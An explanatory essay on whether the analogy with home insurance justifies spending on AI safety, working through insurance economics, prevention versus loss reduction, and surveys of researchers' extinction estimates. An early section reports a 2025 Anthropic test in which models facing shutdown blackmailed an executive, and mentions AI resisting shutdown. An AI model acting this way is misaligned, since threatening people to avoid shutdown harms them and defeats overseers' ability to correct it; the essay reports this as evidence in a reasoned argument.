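# Household insurance as a model for spending on AI safety

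## What does the comparison with home insurance claim?

A household with home insurance pays a company a fixed premium in advance, and the company pays for the damage if the house burns. Few policyholders have a fire in any one year. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, put the annual chance at about 1 in 300 in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Households still buy insurance, and some people who want more spending on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the same reasoning applies to AI. If it makes sense to insure against a fire that will probably never happen, they say, then a society should spend something to protect against an AI disaster, even if it thinks one is unlikely.

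### AI safety work and the fear behind it

AI safety work means research, testing, safeguards and oversight that aim to make serious harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. Alignment researchers try to get a system to pursue what people actually want, and interpretability researchers look inside a model for the reasons behind its outputs. Testers evaluate models before release, "red teams" attack them to find failures, and developers monitor them in use. Leigh lists all of these, along with transparency between countries, and expects none of them to be enough alone.

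An AI catastrophe is very large harm caused by AI systems. Extinction, the death of all humans, is the extreme case. The distinction matters to an argument because most catastrophes leave survivors who can rebuild.

Much of the fear comes from what researchers call the alignment problem. Developers have to turn complicated human aims into an objective that a machine can optimise, and the machine may sacrifice whatever they leave out. Such a system can do damage without malice if its goal differs from what people want and it is competent enough that they notice too late to correct it. Gathering resources and resisting shutdown also help with a wide range of goals. Leigh's lecture describes a test from 2025 in which the AI company Anthropic gave a model the role of email agent at an invented firm. The model learned that an executive was having an affair and that he meant to shut the model down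 that day, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he relented. Most of the other leading models given the same scenario resorted to blackmail most of the time. Because Anthropic built the scenario, the result doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, but nobody had instructed the models to blackmail anyone.

Evidence of how likely researchers think the worst outcomes are comes mainly from surveys. The largest that Leigh cites, by Grace and colleagues, asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. The question had three different wordings. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave more than 10%. These answers are judgements that don't rest on a record of past cases, and they cover more than extinction, but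 they do show that the worry reaches well beyond campaigners. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the field's best-known experts signed it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* quotes the statement and disputes it, arguing that attention to a rogue superintelligence may draw regulators and researchers away from surveillance, disinformation and manipulation.

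### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the comparison runs as follows.

1. A household insures its home against a fire that it does not expect.
2. This is prudent, because the fire would ruin the household and the premium is small.
3. An AI catastrophe is also unlikely, and it would be ruinous for society.
4. So modest spending on AI safety is prudent for society.

The conclusion follows from the premises above only if safety spending relates to a catastrophe roughly as an insurance premium relates to a house fire. That assumption combines three separate claims, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

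One claim is that a loss need not be likely to justify paying to protect against it. This depends on whether a small probability of a very large loss can outweigh a certain cost, and on how small the probability can get before it no longer does. Home insurance is good evidence for the claim, since millions of people buy it and few regard them as foolish.

The comparison also claims that the payment should be modest. Home insurance gives much weaker support for this claim, because a premium is small only when the risk is small. If a $300,000 house has a 1 in 300 chance of burning down each year, the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is $1,000 a year. If the chance were 1 in 20, the expected loss would be $15,000 a year, which no household would call modest. Testing the claim for AI requires estimates of the danger and of how much a given amount of spending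 would reduce it.

The last claim is that safety work serves the same function for society as insurance does for a household. A fire policy pays out after a fire but doesn't make one less likely, whereas most safety work tries to prevent the loss. Whether that difference weakens or strengthens the comparison depends on what each kind of spending achieves, not on the likelihood of a catastrophe or the size of the bill.

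Premise 3 also needs checking. At 1 in 300 a year, a household that stays in one house for fifty years has about a 15% chance of at least one fire. The median researcher in the survey put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 5% or 10%. On those figures, an AI catastrophe is about as unlikely as a fire over those fifty years. However, the fire figure comes from long runs of data and the AI figure from opinion, and people who think the researchers are badly wrong will not accept the comparison.

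### Who has made the comparison

The clearest documented use of the comparison is in Leigh's lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026. He observed that people insure against "car accidents, sickness, home burglaries and death", and complained that "societies still rely too heavily on luck" when it comes to species-ending risks, by which he chiefly meant AI and engineered pandemics. He mentions house fires separately, as a contrast, because they leave enough data to price a policy and threats to the species do not. He also does not defend a small payment. The figures he cites, from the economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), run from 1% of GDP a year to more than 8%, which is hard to describe as "modest". Leigh therefore endorses the claim about likelihood, and he assumes the claim about function when he refers to safeguards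 as insurance.

Leigh has been linked to the insurance comparison for some years. When he published an earlier book on existential risk and populism, The Canberra Times reported that he thought humanity "must take out an insurance policy to prevent the apocalypse". The wording is the reporter's, and it confuses insurance with prevention, which insurance policies don't provide.

Martin Rees, the British astronomer, has used the language of premiums for longer, though here he applied it to dangers other than AI. Writing in the New Statesman (2014), he calculated a premium "by multiplying probability by consequences" and concluded that reducing the risk from asteroids was worth a billion dollars a year. (That formula gives the expected loss; a real premium also covers the insurer's costs and profit.) The money would go on prevention, which meant tracking the million or so asteroids wider than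 50 metres whose paths might cross the earth's, and learning to nudge a dangerous one off course a few years ahead. In a talk from about 2017, Rees imagined an asteroid with a 10% chance of striking in 2100 and said he thought nobody would leave the problem to richer and better-equipped people fifty years later. He drew the same lesson for climate change, saying it is "worth paying an insurance premium now" even against an uncertain risk. His argument supports the claim about likelihood. His billion-dollar figure does not carry over to AI, because astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit, and Rees noted that the yearly danger from them is not growing.

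Insurance also appears in explanations of other people's work. In the investment newsletter *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, Klement writes that Jones began from an insurance analogy, in which a government or an insurer should pay $100,000 to cut one person's risk of death by one percentage point. That sum is 1% of the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. But the payment is for making death less likely, which a life insurance policy does not do.

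In an internet forum exchange about life insurance, a defender of work on existential risk asked whether a healthy 30-year-old, with less than a 0.1% chance of dying, is irrational to buy cover for the family. A critic answered that the insurer is not gambling, since it spreads the risk over millions of customers, whereas humanity is a single customer with nobody to share the risk with. The defender replied that the buyer, too, can die only once. The defender has the stronger argument about likelihood, because the buyer's decision is sensible regardless of the insurer's finances. The critic's point does matter for price, because spreading the risk lets a company offer the family a cheap policy, and humanity has no such company to buy from.

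The record of this argument is thin, given how familiar it sounds. The comparison seems to appear mainly in talks, journalism and forum threads, and no well-known author appears to have set it out in the four steps above. A 2022 contest, *[$20K In Prizes] AI Safety Arguments Competition*, asked for short, persuasive arguments that AI safety matters. The entries posted there included comparisons with vaccines before a pandemic, a fire extinguisher bought in time, and a pile of 100 pills of which five are poison, but none used home insurance.

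The comparison is easy to confuse with two other ideas that use the word "insurance". Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* is about actual policies, whose insurers would set standards, run audits and pay for safety research to avoid claims. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* presents the idea that AI companies should owe money to the people whose lives they put at risk. One calculation there, based on a forecast 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and a value for the world of twenty years of its output, gives about $100 billion a year. In both cases those who build or use AI would pay, whereas the household comparison is about how much society as a whole should set aside.

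### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) reaches the claim about likelihood without using insurance. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he argues from ordinary safety practice that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He coined the slogan in the title because he thought the principle lacked one, and because a *Nature* editorial had just urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present risks.

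Price argues that when one possible mistake is much worse than another, the burden of proof should fall on whoever risks the worse one. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse error. If AI might kill everyone, wrongly dismissing the danger is by far the worse mistake, so those who want to dismiss it have to show that it is extremely improbable. Price takes no side on whether the danger is real, but he objects that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty that the stakes require.

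Price then proposes a limit on acceptable risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked afterwards put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Price wants a stricter limit than NASA's target for a danger to eight billion people, so he turns to commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. He offers the resulting rate, roughly 1 in 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk. It is crude because flights are repeated events that are easy to count, and it is unclear whether the unit for AI would be a model, a year, or the whole development of the technology.

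Even so, the required probability is low enough that the argument applies to some sceptics. Richard Chappell, another philosopher, makes a similar case in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He asks readers to grant only a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will build a technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving, and he concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precaution. One commenter guessed that the chance of human extinction over the next ten years was 1 in 10 million, exactly Price's upper bound, and said this was far too low to make the matter urgent. He still agreed that there should be some investigation and some precautions, so he disagreed with Chappell about how much.

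Price gives no figure for how much to spend. A threshold for taking a risk seriously helps people decide when to start looking into it, but two people who agree that a risk meets the threshold can still disagree by a factor of a thousand about the budget. Chappell gives no figure either, and grants in a footnote that there is plenty of room for disagreement about the form of the response. Bengio likewise moves from uncertainty to precaution in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. *On expected utility, part 2* accepts that a career spent on a 1% risk will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, but holds that it can still be worth it because so much is at stake.

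A low bar also does not show that the money would do any good. Another of Chappell's commenters made this objection most strongly. He argued that AI risk is no longer neglected, that nobody can usefully study how to make the dangerous technology safe because it does not exist yet, and that most of what passes for safety research has no measurable effect on the risk. Chappell answered that he did not know enough about the research to say. Experiments such as Anthropic's blackmail test are some evidence against the commenter's view, because they find worrying behaviour in systems that already exist. But finding such behaviour does not show that researchers can prevent it. Home insurance does not raise this problem, because a fire policy pays out whether or not anyone knows how to stop fires.

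## What does a household get for its premium?

A household that buys fire insurance pays an insurer to take on the cost of a possible loss, which economists call a transfer of risk. This contract is a form of market insurance, which pays money after a loss but does not reduce the damage. Sprinklers and smoke alarms can limit the damage, but they are a separate purchase.

### From the expected loss to the premium

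Suppose a household has a $400,000 house and $100,000 in savings, and each year the house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down. Ignoring smaller fires, the household's expected loss is 0.001 × $400,000, or $400 a year. That figure is an average. In almost every year the household loses nothing, and in a very rare one it loses four-fifths of what it owns.

An insurer can turn that gamble into a fairly steady bill through pooling, which means combining many separate risks so that the total loss becomes predictable. An insurer with 10,000 such households should expect about 10 fires a year, and in roughly three years out of four the number will be between 7 and 13. Claims then average $400 per household, with a typical deviation of about $126. With a million households the typical deviation falls to about $13, although each house is still just as likely to burn.

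Pooling works this well only if the fires are mostly independent. Storms and wildfires damage many houses at once, so even a large pool can have a bad year. In Arkansas, claims came to 120% of premiums in 2022, according to *Examining Homeowner Property Insurance Market Dynamics* (Czajkowski and Harms, 2026), a study from the research centre of the US state insurance regulators' association.

This is one reason the premium has to be higher than $400. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would have nothing left for staff, profit, or capital to carry it through a year like that one. The part of the premium above the expected loss is called the loading. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Homeowners Insurance* (2026), insurers usually work out the total they need in a state to cover expected claims, expenses and profit, then divide it among policyholders according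 to the risk of each property. One California insurer started from a base price of about $492 for fire damage other than wildfire, and took about 32% off for a ten-year-old house.

Insurers sort customers like this to keep each premium close to the household's own risk, because a single price drives the safer customers away. *The Economics of Protection Against Low Probability Events* (Kunreuther, 1981) gives an example in which half the customers have a 10% chance of losing $40 and the other half have a 30% chance. If competing insurers cannot tell the two groups apart, they charge everyone 25 cents per dollar of cover. The riskier customers insure the whole $40, but the safer ones insure only $12 because they would be paying two and a half times their expected loss.

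### Why pay more than the expected loss?

Because of the loading, policyholders as a group pay in more than they get back. A household that cared only about its average wealth would therefore not buy insurance. Most people do buy it, and the standard explanation is that a dollar is worth more to them after a fire than before it. An extra $1,000 may pay for a better holiday while a family has its house and savings, but for a few weeks' rent after the house burns down.

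Economists represent this with a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a person is at each level of wealth. A common choice is the logarithm, under which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to current wealth. In the example, an extra dollar is worth five times as much to the household when it has $100,000 as when it has $500,000.

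To find the most that the household would pay for full cover:

1. With no fire and no insurance, its utility is ln(500,000) = 13.122363.
2. After a fire with no insurance, its utility is ln(100,000) = 11.512925.
3. Its expected utility without insurance is 0.999 × 13.122363 + 0.001 × 11.512925 = 13.120754.
4. A certain wealth of about $499,196 gives the same utility, because ln(499,196) = 13.120754.
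5. The household is therefore equally well off if it pays $500,000 − $499,196 = $804 for full cover or if it carries the risk itself.

By its own preferences, the household is better off buying insurance at any price below $804, even though the insurer expects to pay out only $400. At $900, it should go uninsured.

The answer depends heavily on how much wealth the household would have left after a fire. The table changes only the household's total wealth, keeping the $400,000 house and the 1 in 1,000 chance of fire.

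| Total wealth | Left after an uninsured fire | Most it would pay | Multiple of the $400 expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $420,000 | $20,000 | $1,277 | 3.2 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $804 | 2.0 |
| $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $511 | 1.3 |
| $5,000,000 | $4,600,000 | $417 | 1.04 |

The household with $5 million has 8% of its wealth in the house and would accept a loading of only $17, so almost any real policy would be a bad buy for it. A large loading is worth paying only when the loss would change how the buyer lives.

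The logarithm is a convenient assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If the value of a dollar fell with the square of wealth instead, another standard choice, the household with $500,000 would pay up to $1,992. The logarithm also gives unrealistic results when a household could lose everything. The household's utility after the fire would be minus infinity, so it would give up nearly all its wealth to avoid even a tiny chance of that loss. Real households don't behave this way, since people who lose everything they own still have their earnings, relatives and public support.

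Loading also affects how much cover people should buy. LibreTexts' *An Economic Analysis of Insurance* gives the example of a buyer who has $35,000, a 1% chance of losing $10,000, and preferences equivalent to logarithmic utility. At $1.00 per $100 of cover, which equals the expected loss, the buyer insures the full $10,000. At $1.30, the buyer insures only $1,847, and at $1.40 the buyer would rather sell insurance than buy it. A 30% loading removes most of the demand because the buyer would still have more than two-thirds of the original wealth after an uninsured loss.

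### What US households pay and what insurers pay out

A typical US premium is around $2,000 a year, though the exact average is quite uncertain. In 2024, insurers collected $165.2 billion in premiums on about 103 million policies, an average of $1,600, according to Czajkowski and Harms. Their count appears to include policies for renters and condominium owners, which are usually cheaper, so the average for a detached house is probably higher. GAO used estimated premiums and put the 2024 average at $2,829, according to the environmental news site Earth911. Customers of one agency, Rate Insurance, paid an average of $2,205 in 2025, according to the trade publication HousingWire.

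Fires account for only part of that. From 2018 to 2022, there were about 0.24 fire and lightning claims a year for every 100 insured homes, or about 1 in 417, according to industry data. The average claim was $83,991, a figure that the personal finance site MoneyGeek also gives. The expected fire loss is therefore about $200 per home per year. The claim frequency is a little lower than the 1 in 300 that Leigh used in his lecture. Most fires do not destroy the building, so the average claim is well below the price of most houses. A total loss chance of about 1 in 1,000 is therefore a reasonable assumption for the worked example.

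Most claims are for smaller damage, mainly from wind, hail and water. Across all causes, Czajkowski and Harms count 71.2 paid claims per 1,000 policies in 2024, averaging $13,349 in 2025 dollars. Total losses were $98.2 billion, about 59% of premiums. The true share may be a point or two lower, because the losses also appear to be in 2025 dollars. Insurers therefore kept about 40 cents of each premium dollar for expenses, capital and profit, plus what they earned by investing the money.

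One year of data can't give a reliable estimate of the loading, and 2024 was a good year for insurers. Czajkowski and Harms compared companies' losses with their premiums in each state, and found that losses exceeded premiums in 6% of cases in 2024, compared with 16% in 2022. The share of premiums that goes back to policyholders is probably higher over a longer period.

If the 2024 ratio applied to the worked example, the household would pay about $670 to cover an expected loss of $400, a loading of about 70%. That is reasonable for protection from ruin. The premium is below the household's limit of $804, so full cover is better than none, though if it could choose any amount of cover at that rate, it would insure only about half the value of the house. The same loading is hard to justify for ordinary claims, such as a damaged fence. A loss of $13,349 is under 3% of the household's wealth,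 and it should pay only about 1% more than the expected cost to insure against it.

### Are households good models?

The comparison with AI relies on the idea that ordinary people already behave prudently. About 88% of US homeowners had a policy in 2023, but many of them would have gone without if their mortgage lender had not required one. Lenders usually make borrowers pay for cover for as long as the loan lasts, because the loan is secured on the house. The high rate of cover is therefore partly a result of lenders' caution rather than households' own prudence.

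Evidence from purchases that people make freely is more useful. Cicchetti and Dubin (1994), in *A Microeconometric Analysis of Risk Aversion and the Decision to Self-Insure*, studied a very small insurance decision, whether to pay a telephone company a monthly fee to cover faults in the wiring inside the home. They started with the records of about 25,000 Colorado customers. The company had enrolled earlier customers automatically, so Cicchetti and Dubin kept only the households that had started service after March 1982 and had made an active choice. After they also removed employees and incomplete records, 10,644 households remained.

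In any month a customer had a little under a 0.5% chance of a fault, and a repair cost about $55, so the expected cost was about 26 cents a month. The company charged about 45 cents, and 57% of the households paid it. A customer could expect a fault roughly once in 17 years, and would pay more than $90 in premiums over that time to avoid a $55 bill.

Cicchetti and Dubin read their results as support for the standard theory. Households in areas with more faults were more likely to buy, and richer households were less likely to. Customers also behaved as if they knew the true chance of a fault, whereas laboratory studies usually find that people exaggerate small probabilities. But the estimates imply that the average household would have paid only 26.4 cents to avoid the risk, a fifth of a cent more than the expected cost. Risk aversion therefore explains almost none of the gap between 26 and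 45 cents. Cicchetti and Dubin attribute part of the demand to marketing, to a preference for the status quo, and to customers who wanted priority service. Some of these are sensible reasons to pay, since finding a repairer is a nuisance, but they have little to do with protection from a ruinous loss.

The economist Justin Sydnor found a similar pattern in home insurance. He studied how customers chose their deductible, the part of each claim that the household pays itself. A lower deductible comes with a higher premium, so the choice shows how much a customer will pay to avoid a modest loss. Most customers chose low deductibles even though the extra premium was well above the expected value of the extra cover.

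Some arithmetic shows why economists find this hard to explain. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of making a claim each year and can reduce its deductible from $1,000 to $500. The change saves it $500 if it claims, so the expected value is $25 a year. A household with $500,000 and logarithmic utility would pay up to about $25.04. If it pays much more than that, either it fears a $500 bill far more than its wealth would justify, or it hasn't calculated what the lower deductible is worth.

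With floods, people make the opposite mistake. In 1969 the US government, in partnership with private insurers, began offering subsidised flood cover on a large scale. Kunreuther reported that more than a decade later, despite the large subsidy, few residents of flood-prone areas bought it unless a new mortgage required it. His evidence is the take-up of a real programme, so it cannot isolate one cause, but he attributes much of the failure to poor information about the hazard and the cover available. He adds that most insurance agents did little to promote the policies. He also mentions seat belts, which few people at the time chose to wear although they knew belts reduced injuries.

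Suppose the government offered the household in the worked example full fire cover for $200, half its expected loss. With logarithmic utility, the household would refuse only if it believed that the chance of losing the house was below about 1 in 4,000, when the true chance was 1 in 1,000. People who turn down heavily subsidised cover either badly underestimate the danger or treat any sufficiently small chance as zero.

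So households pay too much to avoid losses that they could easily absorb, and too little to avoid some that could ruin them. Their buying habits are therefore a poor argument for society to spend on AI safety. A better argument uses the reasoning in the worked example, which shows when insurance is worth buying, whether or not people follow it. The flood evidence also gives a reason to expect too little spending on rare disasters, although it doesn't show that any particular one deserves more money.

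### Does the case for insurance depend on pooling?

The critic in the forum exchange on life insurance and existential risk objected that humanity has no risk pool to join. This objection holds only if joining a pool is the reason insurance makes sense for a household.

Pooling explains why the company can sell the policy, but not why the household wants it. The calculation that led to $804 used only the household's wealth, the size of the loss and the probability of a fire. The household would face the same choice between a certain payment and a small chance of ruin whether the company had one customer or a million.

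Insurance can work even without a pool to average out losses. Suppose the household has a neighbour with $50 million and the same logarithmic utility. Losing $400,000 would cost the neighbour less than 1% of their wealth, so they would agree to cover the house for about $402 a year. The household would pay up to $804, so any price between the two leaves both better off. The trade works because the neighbour can bear the loss much more easily than the household can.

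Humanity has no insurer or richer neighbour to compensate it for a loss, so its money would have to buy something other than a payout. The lack of insurance doesn't make the risk any less worth paying to avoid, just as a household that no company would cover would still have reason to buy a smoke alarm.

The critic's next argument was better. He said insurance is rational because money is worth less to a household the more it has, so the household gives up a little of its least valuable money to protect its most valuable. Lives are different, he said, because the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. He concluded that a project certain to save one life is better than one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 1,000, although both save one life on average.

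His account of why people insure is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If every life counts equally and the aim is to save as many as possible on average, the two projects are equally good. To prefer the certain one because it is less risky, he would have to give the later lives less weight than the first, but he denied that they count for less. He could instead hold that certainty matters for its own sake, but he needs another argument for that, because it doesn't follow from the equal value of lives.

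His premise does imply that the willingness to pay a loading disappears. In the household example, if money had the same value before and after a fire, the most the household should pay would fall from $804 to $400. A society that valued lives in this way would have no reason to pay extra to avoid uncertainty, but it should still pay up to the expected benefit.

Another participant pointed out that there are many ways to reduce existential risk, so one project could fail without all of them failing. The critic answered that this still leaves no reliable way to compare speculative projects with proven ones. A separate comment in the thread gave the example of a one-dollar lottery ticket with a 1 in 10^99 chance of winning 10^100 dollars. The ticket is worth ten dollars on average, but almost everyone would refuse it. The example is a fair challenge to anyone who would multiply any probability,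 however tiny, by any prize, however large. But the chance of a house fire is far higher than the chance of winning that lottery, and so are the 5% and 10% that the median AI researcher gave in the survey described earlier.

### A year without a fire

A year without a fire doesn't show that the household was foolish to pay its $670 premium, though it may feel that it wasted the money. It knew when it bought the policy that the house wouldn't burn in 999 years out of 1,000. Even if it kept the policy for fifty years, and paid more than $33,000 in premiums, it would have about a 95% chance of never losing the house. If the lack of a fire made the purchase foolish, nearly all fire insurance would be foolish, including policies priced at half their expected value.

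It makes sense to judge a premium by whether it was reasonable given what the household knew when it bought the cover. A household that paid $5,000 for the same cover and then had a fire would have come out far ahead, but it would still have paid more than six times what the cover was worth to it at the time of purchase. A telephone customer whose wiring failed in the first month also came out ahead, but that doesn't make 45 cents a good price for the contract.

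A household does learn a little about its risk from a year without a fire. If it initially thought its annual chance of a fire was equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, it should put the probability of the lower figure at 50.2% after one year without a fire, and at about 61% after fifty. That would still leave about a 39% chance that the higher figure was correct, so it would be unwise to cancel the policy because of a few uneventful years.

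A household can check whether its premium was reasonable without waiting for a fire of its own, because other people's fires are far more informative than its own experience. US insurers paid more than seven million homeowners claims in 2024, and records on that scale show how often houses burn, what the damage costs, and whether insurers pay.

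## Is AI safety work insurance or prevention?

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three kinds of protection that a household can buy against a loss such as a fire. Market insurance moves money from the outcome in which the house stands to the one in which it burns. Loss reduction, which they called self-insurance, makes the loss smaller. Prevention, which they called self-protection, makes a fire less likely without changing the size of the loss.

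Most AI safety work is prevention. This weakens the comparison with insurance only if the reasons for buying insurance do not also apply to paying for prevention.

### What each purchase changes

Write w for the household's wealth, L for the loss, p for its probability and u for the utility function. If the household spends nothing, its expected utility is (1 − p) × u(w) + p × u(w − L). Each purchase changes a different part of that expression:

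- Market insurance with premium m and payout s gives (1 − p) × u(w − m) + p × u(w − m − L + s).
- Loss reduction at cost c gives (1 − p) × u(w − c) + p × u(w − c − l), where l is smaller than L.
- Prevention at cost c gives (1 − q) × u(w − c) + q × u(w − c − L), where q is smaller than p.

The household in the worked example has $500,000 in wealth, including a $400,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. It can spend $200 a year on a policy that pays half the value of the house, on fire-resistant walls that halve the damage, or on a sprinkler that halves the chance of losing the house. Each option lowers the household's expected annual loss from fire from $400 to $200.

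| Purchase at $200 a year | Wealth without a fire | Wealth after a fire | Chance of the loss | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500,000 | $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | |
| Half cover | $499,800 | $299,800 | 1 in 1,000 | $549 |
| Resistant walls | $499,800 | $299,800 | 1 in 1,000 | $549 |
| Sprinkler | $499,800 | $99,800 | 1 in 2,000 | $401 |

With logarithmic utility, the household would pay about $400 for the sprinkler, twice what it saves on average. So the central argument for insurance also applies to prevention, since a household that fears ruin should pay extra to make ruin less likely. The household would pay even more for the policy or the walls, because they improve the worst outcome, whereas a household with a sprinkler is just as poor if the house burns down anyway.

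An insurance policy and fire-resistant walls look identical in a household's accounts, but they affect society very differently. After a fire, the policy spreads the bill among other policyholders but the house is still ruined, while the walls save half of it. Insurance redistributes a loss among people, so a society that wants to lose less in total has to pay for loss reduction or prevention.

AI safety work, like a sprinkler, can be called prevention or loss reduction, depending on which loss the buyer has in mind. The example counts only the destruction of the house. A sprinkler makes that loss less likely, so it counts as prevention even though it works only after a fire has started. Someone who counted every fire, including small ones, would call the same sprinkler loss reduction.

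The economists Cook and Graham note that Ehrlich and Becker dealt with goods that have a market value, and that irreplaceable things need a theory of their own. Under a standard assumption about risk aversion, richer people spend less on reducing a financial loss. But in Lee's model, in *Wealth Effects on Self-Insurance and Self-Protection against Monetary and Nonmonetary Losses* (2005), greater wealth can raise spending on both prevention and loss reduction when the loss is nonmonetary, such as a loss of health. Most of what people fear from an AI catastrophe is also nonmonetary.

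### Where AI safety work belongs

Alignment research is prevention, because it is meant to make systems less likely to pursue harmful goals. Testing before release is prevention too, but only if the developer fixes or holds back a model when a test finds dangerous behaviour.

Incident response is loss reduction, because a team that can shut down a misbehaving system within an hour limits the damage but doesn't prevent the misbehavior. Wider resilience, such as hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail, is also loss reduction. Liability cover for AI companies is market insurance, since it pays claims after the harm, although some insurers also fund or demand safety work to keep claims down.

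In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) roughly divide safety work into attempts to avoid failure, such as interpretability and research that teaches systems human values, and ways to limit failure, such as containment and reliable off-switches. Some work falls into both groups, such as adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to resist.

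Developers and governments can also combine several safeguards, as a household can have both an alarm and a sprinkler. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. The science might stall, the world might ban the most powerful systems, those systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. *What are the odds?* (2025) traces the structure of this scheme to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The protection depends on how reliable each safeguard is and whether they fail independently. If four safeguards each had a 50% chance of failing and failed independently, all four would fail about 6% of the time. If they shared a weakness and always failed together,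 all four would fail 50% of the time. A budget spread over four similar methods may therefore buy much less safety than it appears to.

### Why caution can reduce spending on prevention

In 1985 the economists Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed that a more cautious household may well spend less on prevention than a less cautious one. Peter's survey of the field, *The economics of self-protection* (2024), explains this counterintuitive result with an example. Someone has 200 (say, in thousands of dollars) and a 65% chance of losing 100. For 30, they can cut that chance to 35%.

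Suppose a household has 200 and could lose 100, and spending 30 on prevention cuts the chance of that loss from 65% to 35%. Without prevention, the household ends up with either 200 or 100. With prevention, it ends up with either 170 or 70. Average wealth is 135 in both cases and the variance is the same, but the worst outcome falls from 100 to 70 because the money spent on prevention is gone even if the loss happens. A household that cared only about the average would pay up to 30 for this prevention, while a more cautious one with logarithmic utility would pay only about 27.

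Ehrlich and Becker had already given the reason: "Unlike insurance, self-protection does not redistribute income." Prevention therefore leaves its buyer poorer whether or not the loss occurs. A cautious person wants to make the loss less likely but also wants to have as much as possible left if it happens, and these aims conflict.

Fourteen years after the note, Jullien and colleagues worked out when each aim outweighs the other. According to Peter, they proved that greater risk aversion raises spending on prevention if and only if the loss is unlikely enough at the level of prevention the less cautious person would choose. The table shows this pattern for the household in the worked example. Its wealth and house stay the same, and only the initial chance of losing the house changes, which the household can pay to halve.

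| Initial chance of the loss | Expected saving from halving it | Most the household would pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200 | $401 | 2.0 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $3,930 | 2.0 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $31,400 | 1.6 |
| 30% | $60,000 | $59,200 | 0.99 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $68,800 | 0.7 |

Above a risk of about 29%, this household no longer pays extra out of caution and would pay less than the expected saving. It would still pay far more in dollars at 50% than at 0.1%, so a higher risk is never a reason to spend less.

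The 29% is specific to this example. Other people have other thresholds, and Peter warns that the theory is hard to test because the threshold depends on the preferences of both people being compared. Eeckhoudt and Christian Gollier found a simpler benchmark in 2005. They showed that if a person who is indifferent to risk would choose a level of prevention that leaves a 50% chance of loss, anyone who especially dislikes bad surprises at the bottom of the range would choose less prevention than that person. Below 50%, ordinary risk aversion pushes spending up, while that special dislike pushes it down. Sweeney and Beard's 1992 result was even more discouraging. They showed that for any two people, there is some form of prevention on which the first would spend more and another on which the second would.

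For AI, this theory mostly supports spending. The median researcher's 5% or 10% falls in the range where the household pays well above its expected saving. The theory also assumes that the cost of prevention and the loss come out of the same wealth at the same time. Mario Menegatti pointed out in 2009 that people often pay for prevention years before the danger arrives. The money then comes out of present income, and unless they would otherwise have saved it, the worst later outcome is no worse than before. The spending would not make an extinction worse either, because nobody would be left to need the money.

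The case for prevention doesn't depend on aversion to risk. Ehrlich and Becker suggested that people who like risk could have as strong an incentive to prevent a loss as people who avoid it. Even a household that cares only about averages gains from buying the sprinkler, which costs $150 and saves $200 on average. Market insurance with a loading is never worth buying for such a household. People who argue for AI safety work therefore have less need to appeal to the fear of ruin than insurance salesmen do, but they need evidence that the work is effective.

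### Knowing whether prevention works

An insurance policy states what the insurer will pay. Buyers can compare policies before a fire and sue if the insurer refuses to pay afterward. Nobody promises the buyer of a sprinkler a particular result, and the sprinkler may fail.

Unreliability alone is easy to put into the price. If the household thinks there is a 60% chance that the sprinkler halves the risk and a 40% chance that it does nothing, the average reduction falls from 5 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and the most it should pay falls from $401 to about $241. Doubts about AI safety work have the same effect. They lower the price that is worth paying, but to bring it to zero a critic would have to be sure that the work achieves nothing. (Unreliability does make the effect of caution even less predictable, as Briys and colleagues showed in 1991.)

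Estimating the 60% is much harder. A sprinkler would raise a household's chance of going fifty years without losing its house only from 95% to 97.5%, so the household would learn little from its own experience. Someone comparing a million homes without sprinklers to a million with them would expect about 1,000 total losses a year in the first group and 500 in the second, and would know within a year how much sprinklers help. Humanity can't run that comparison for catastrophes because it has only one civilisation.

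Paying by results would not work either. Peter mentions a model in which a client pays a lawyer only if the case succeeds, which protects the client from paying for useless work. A safety researcher could hardly accept the same contract, because success would look like an ordinary year, which most people expect even without the research.

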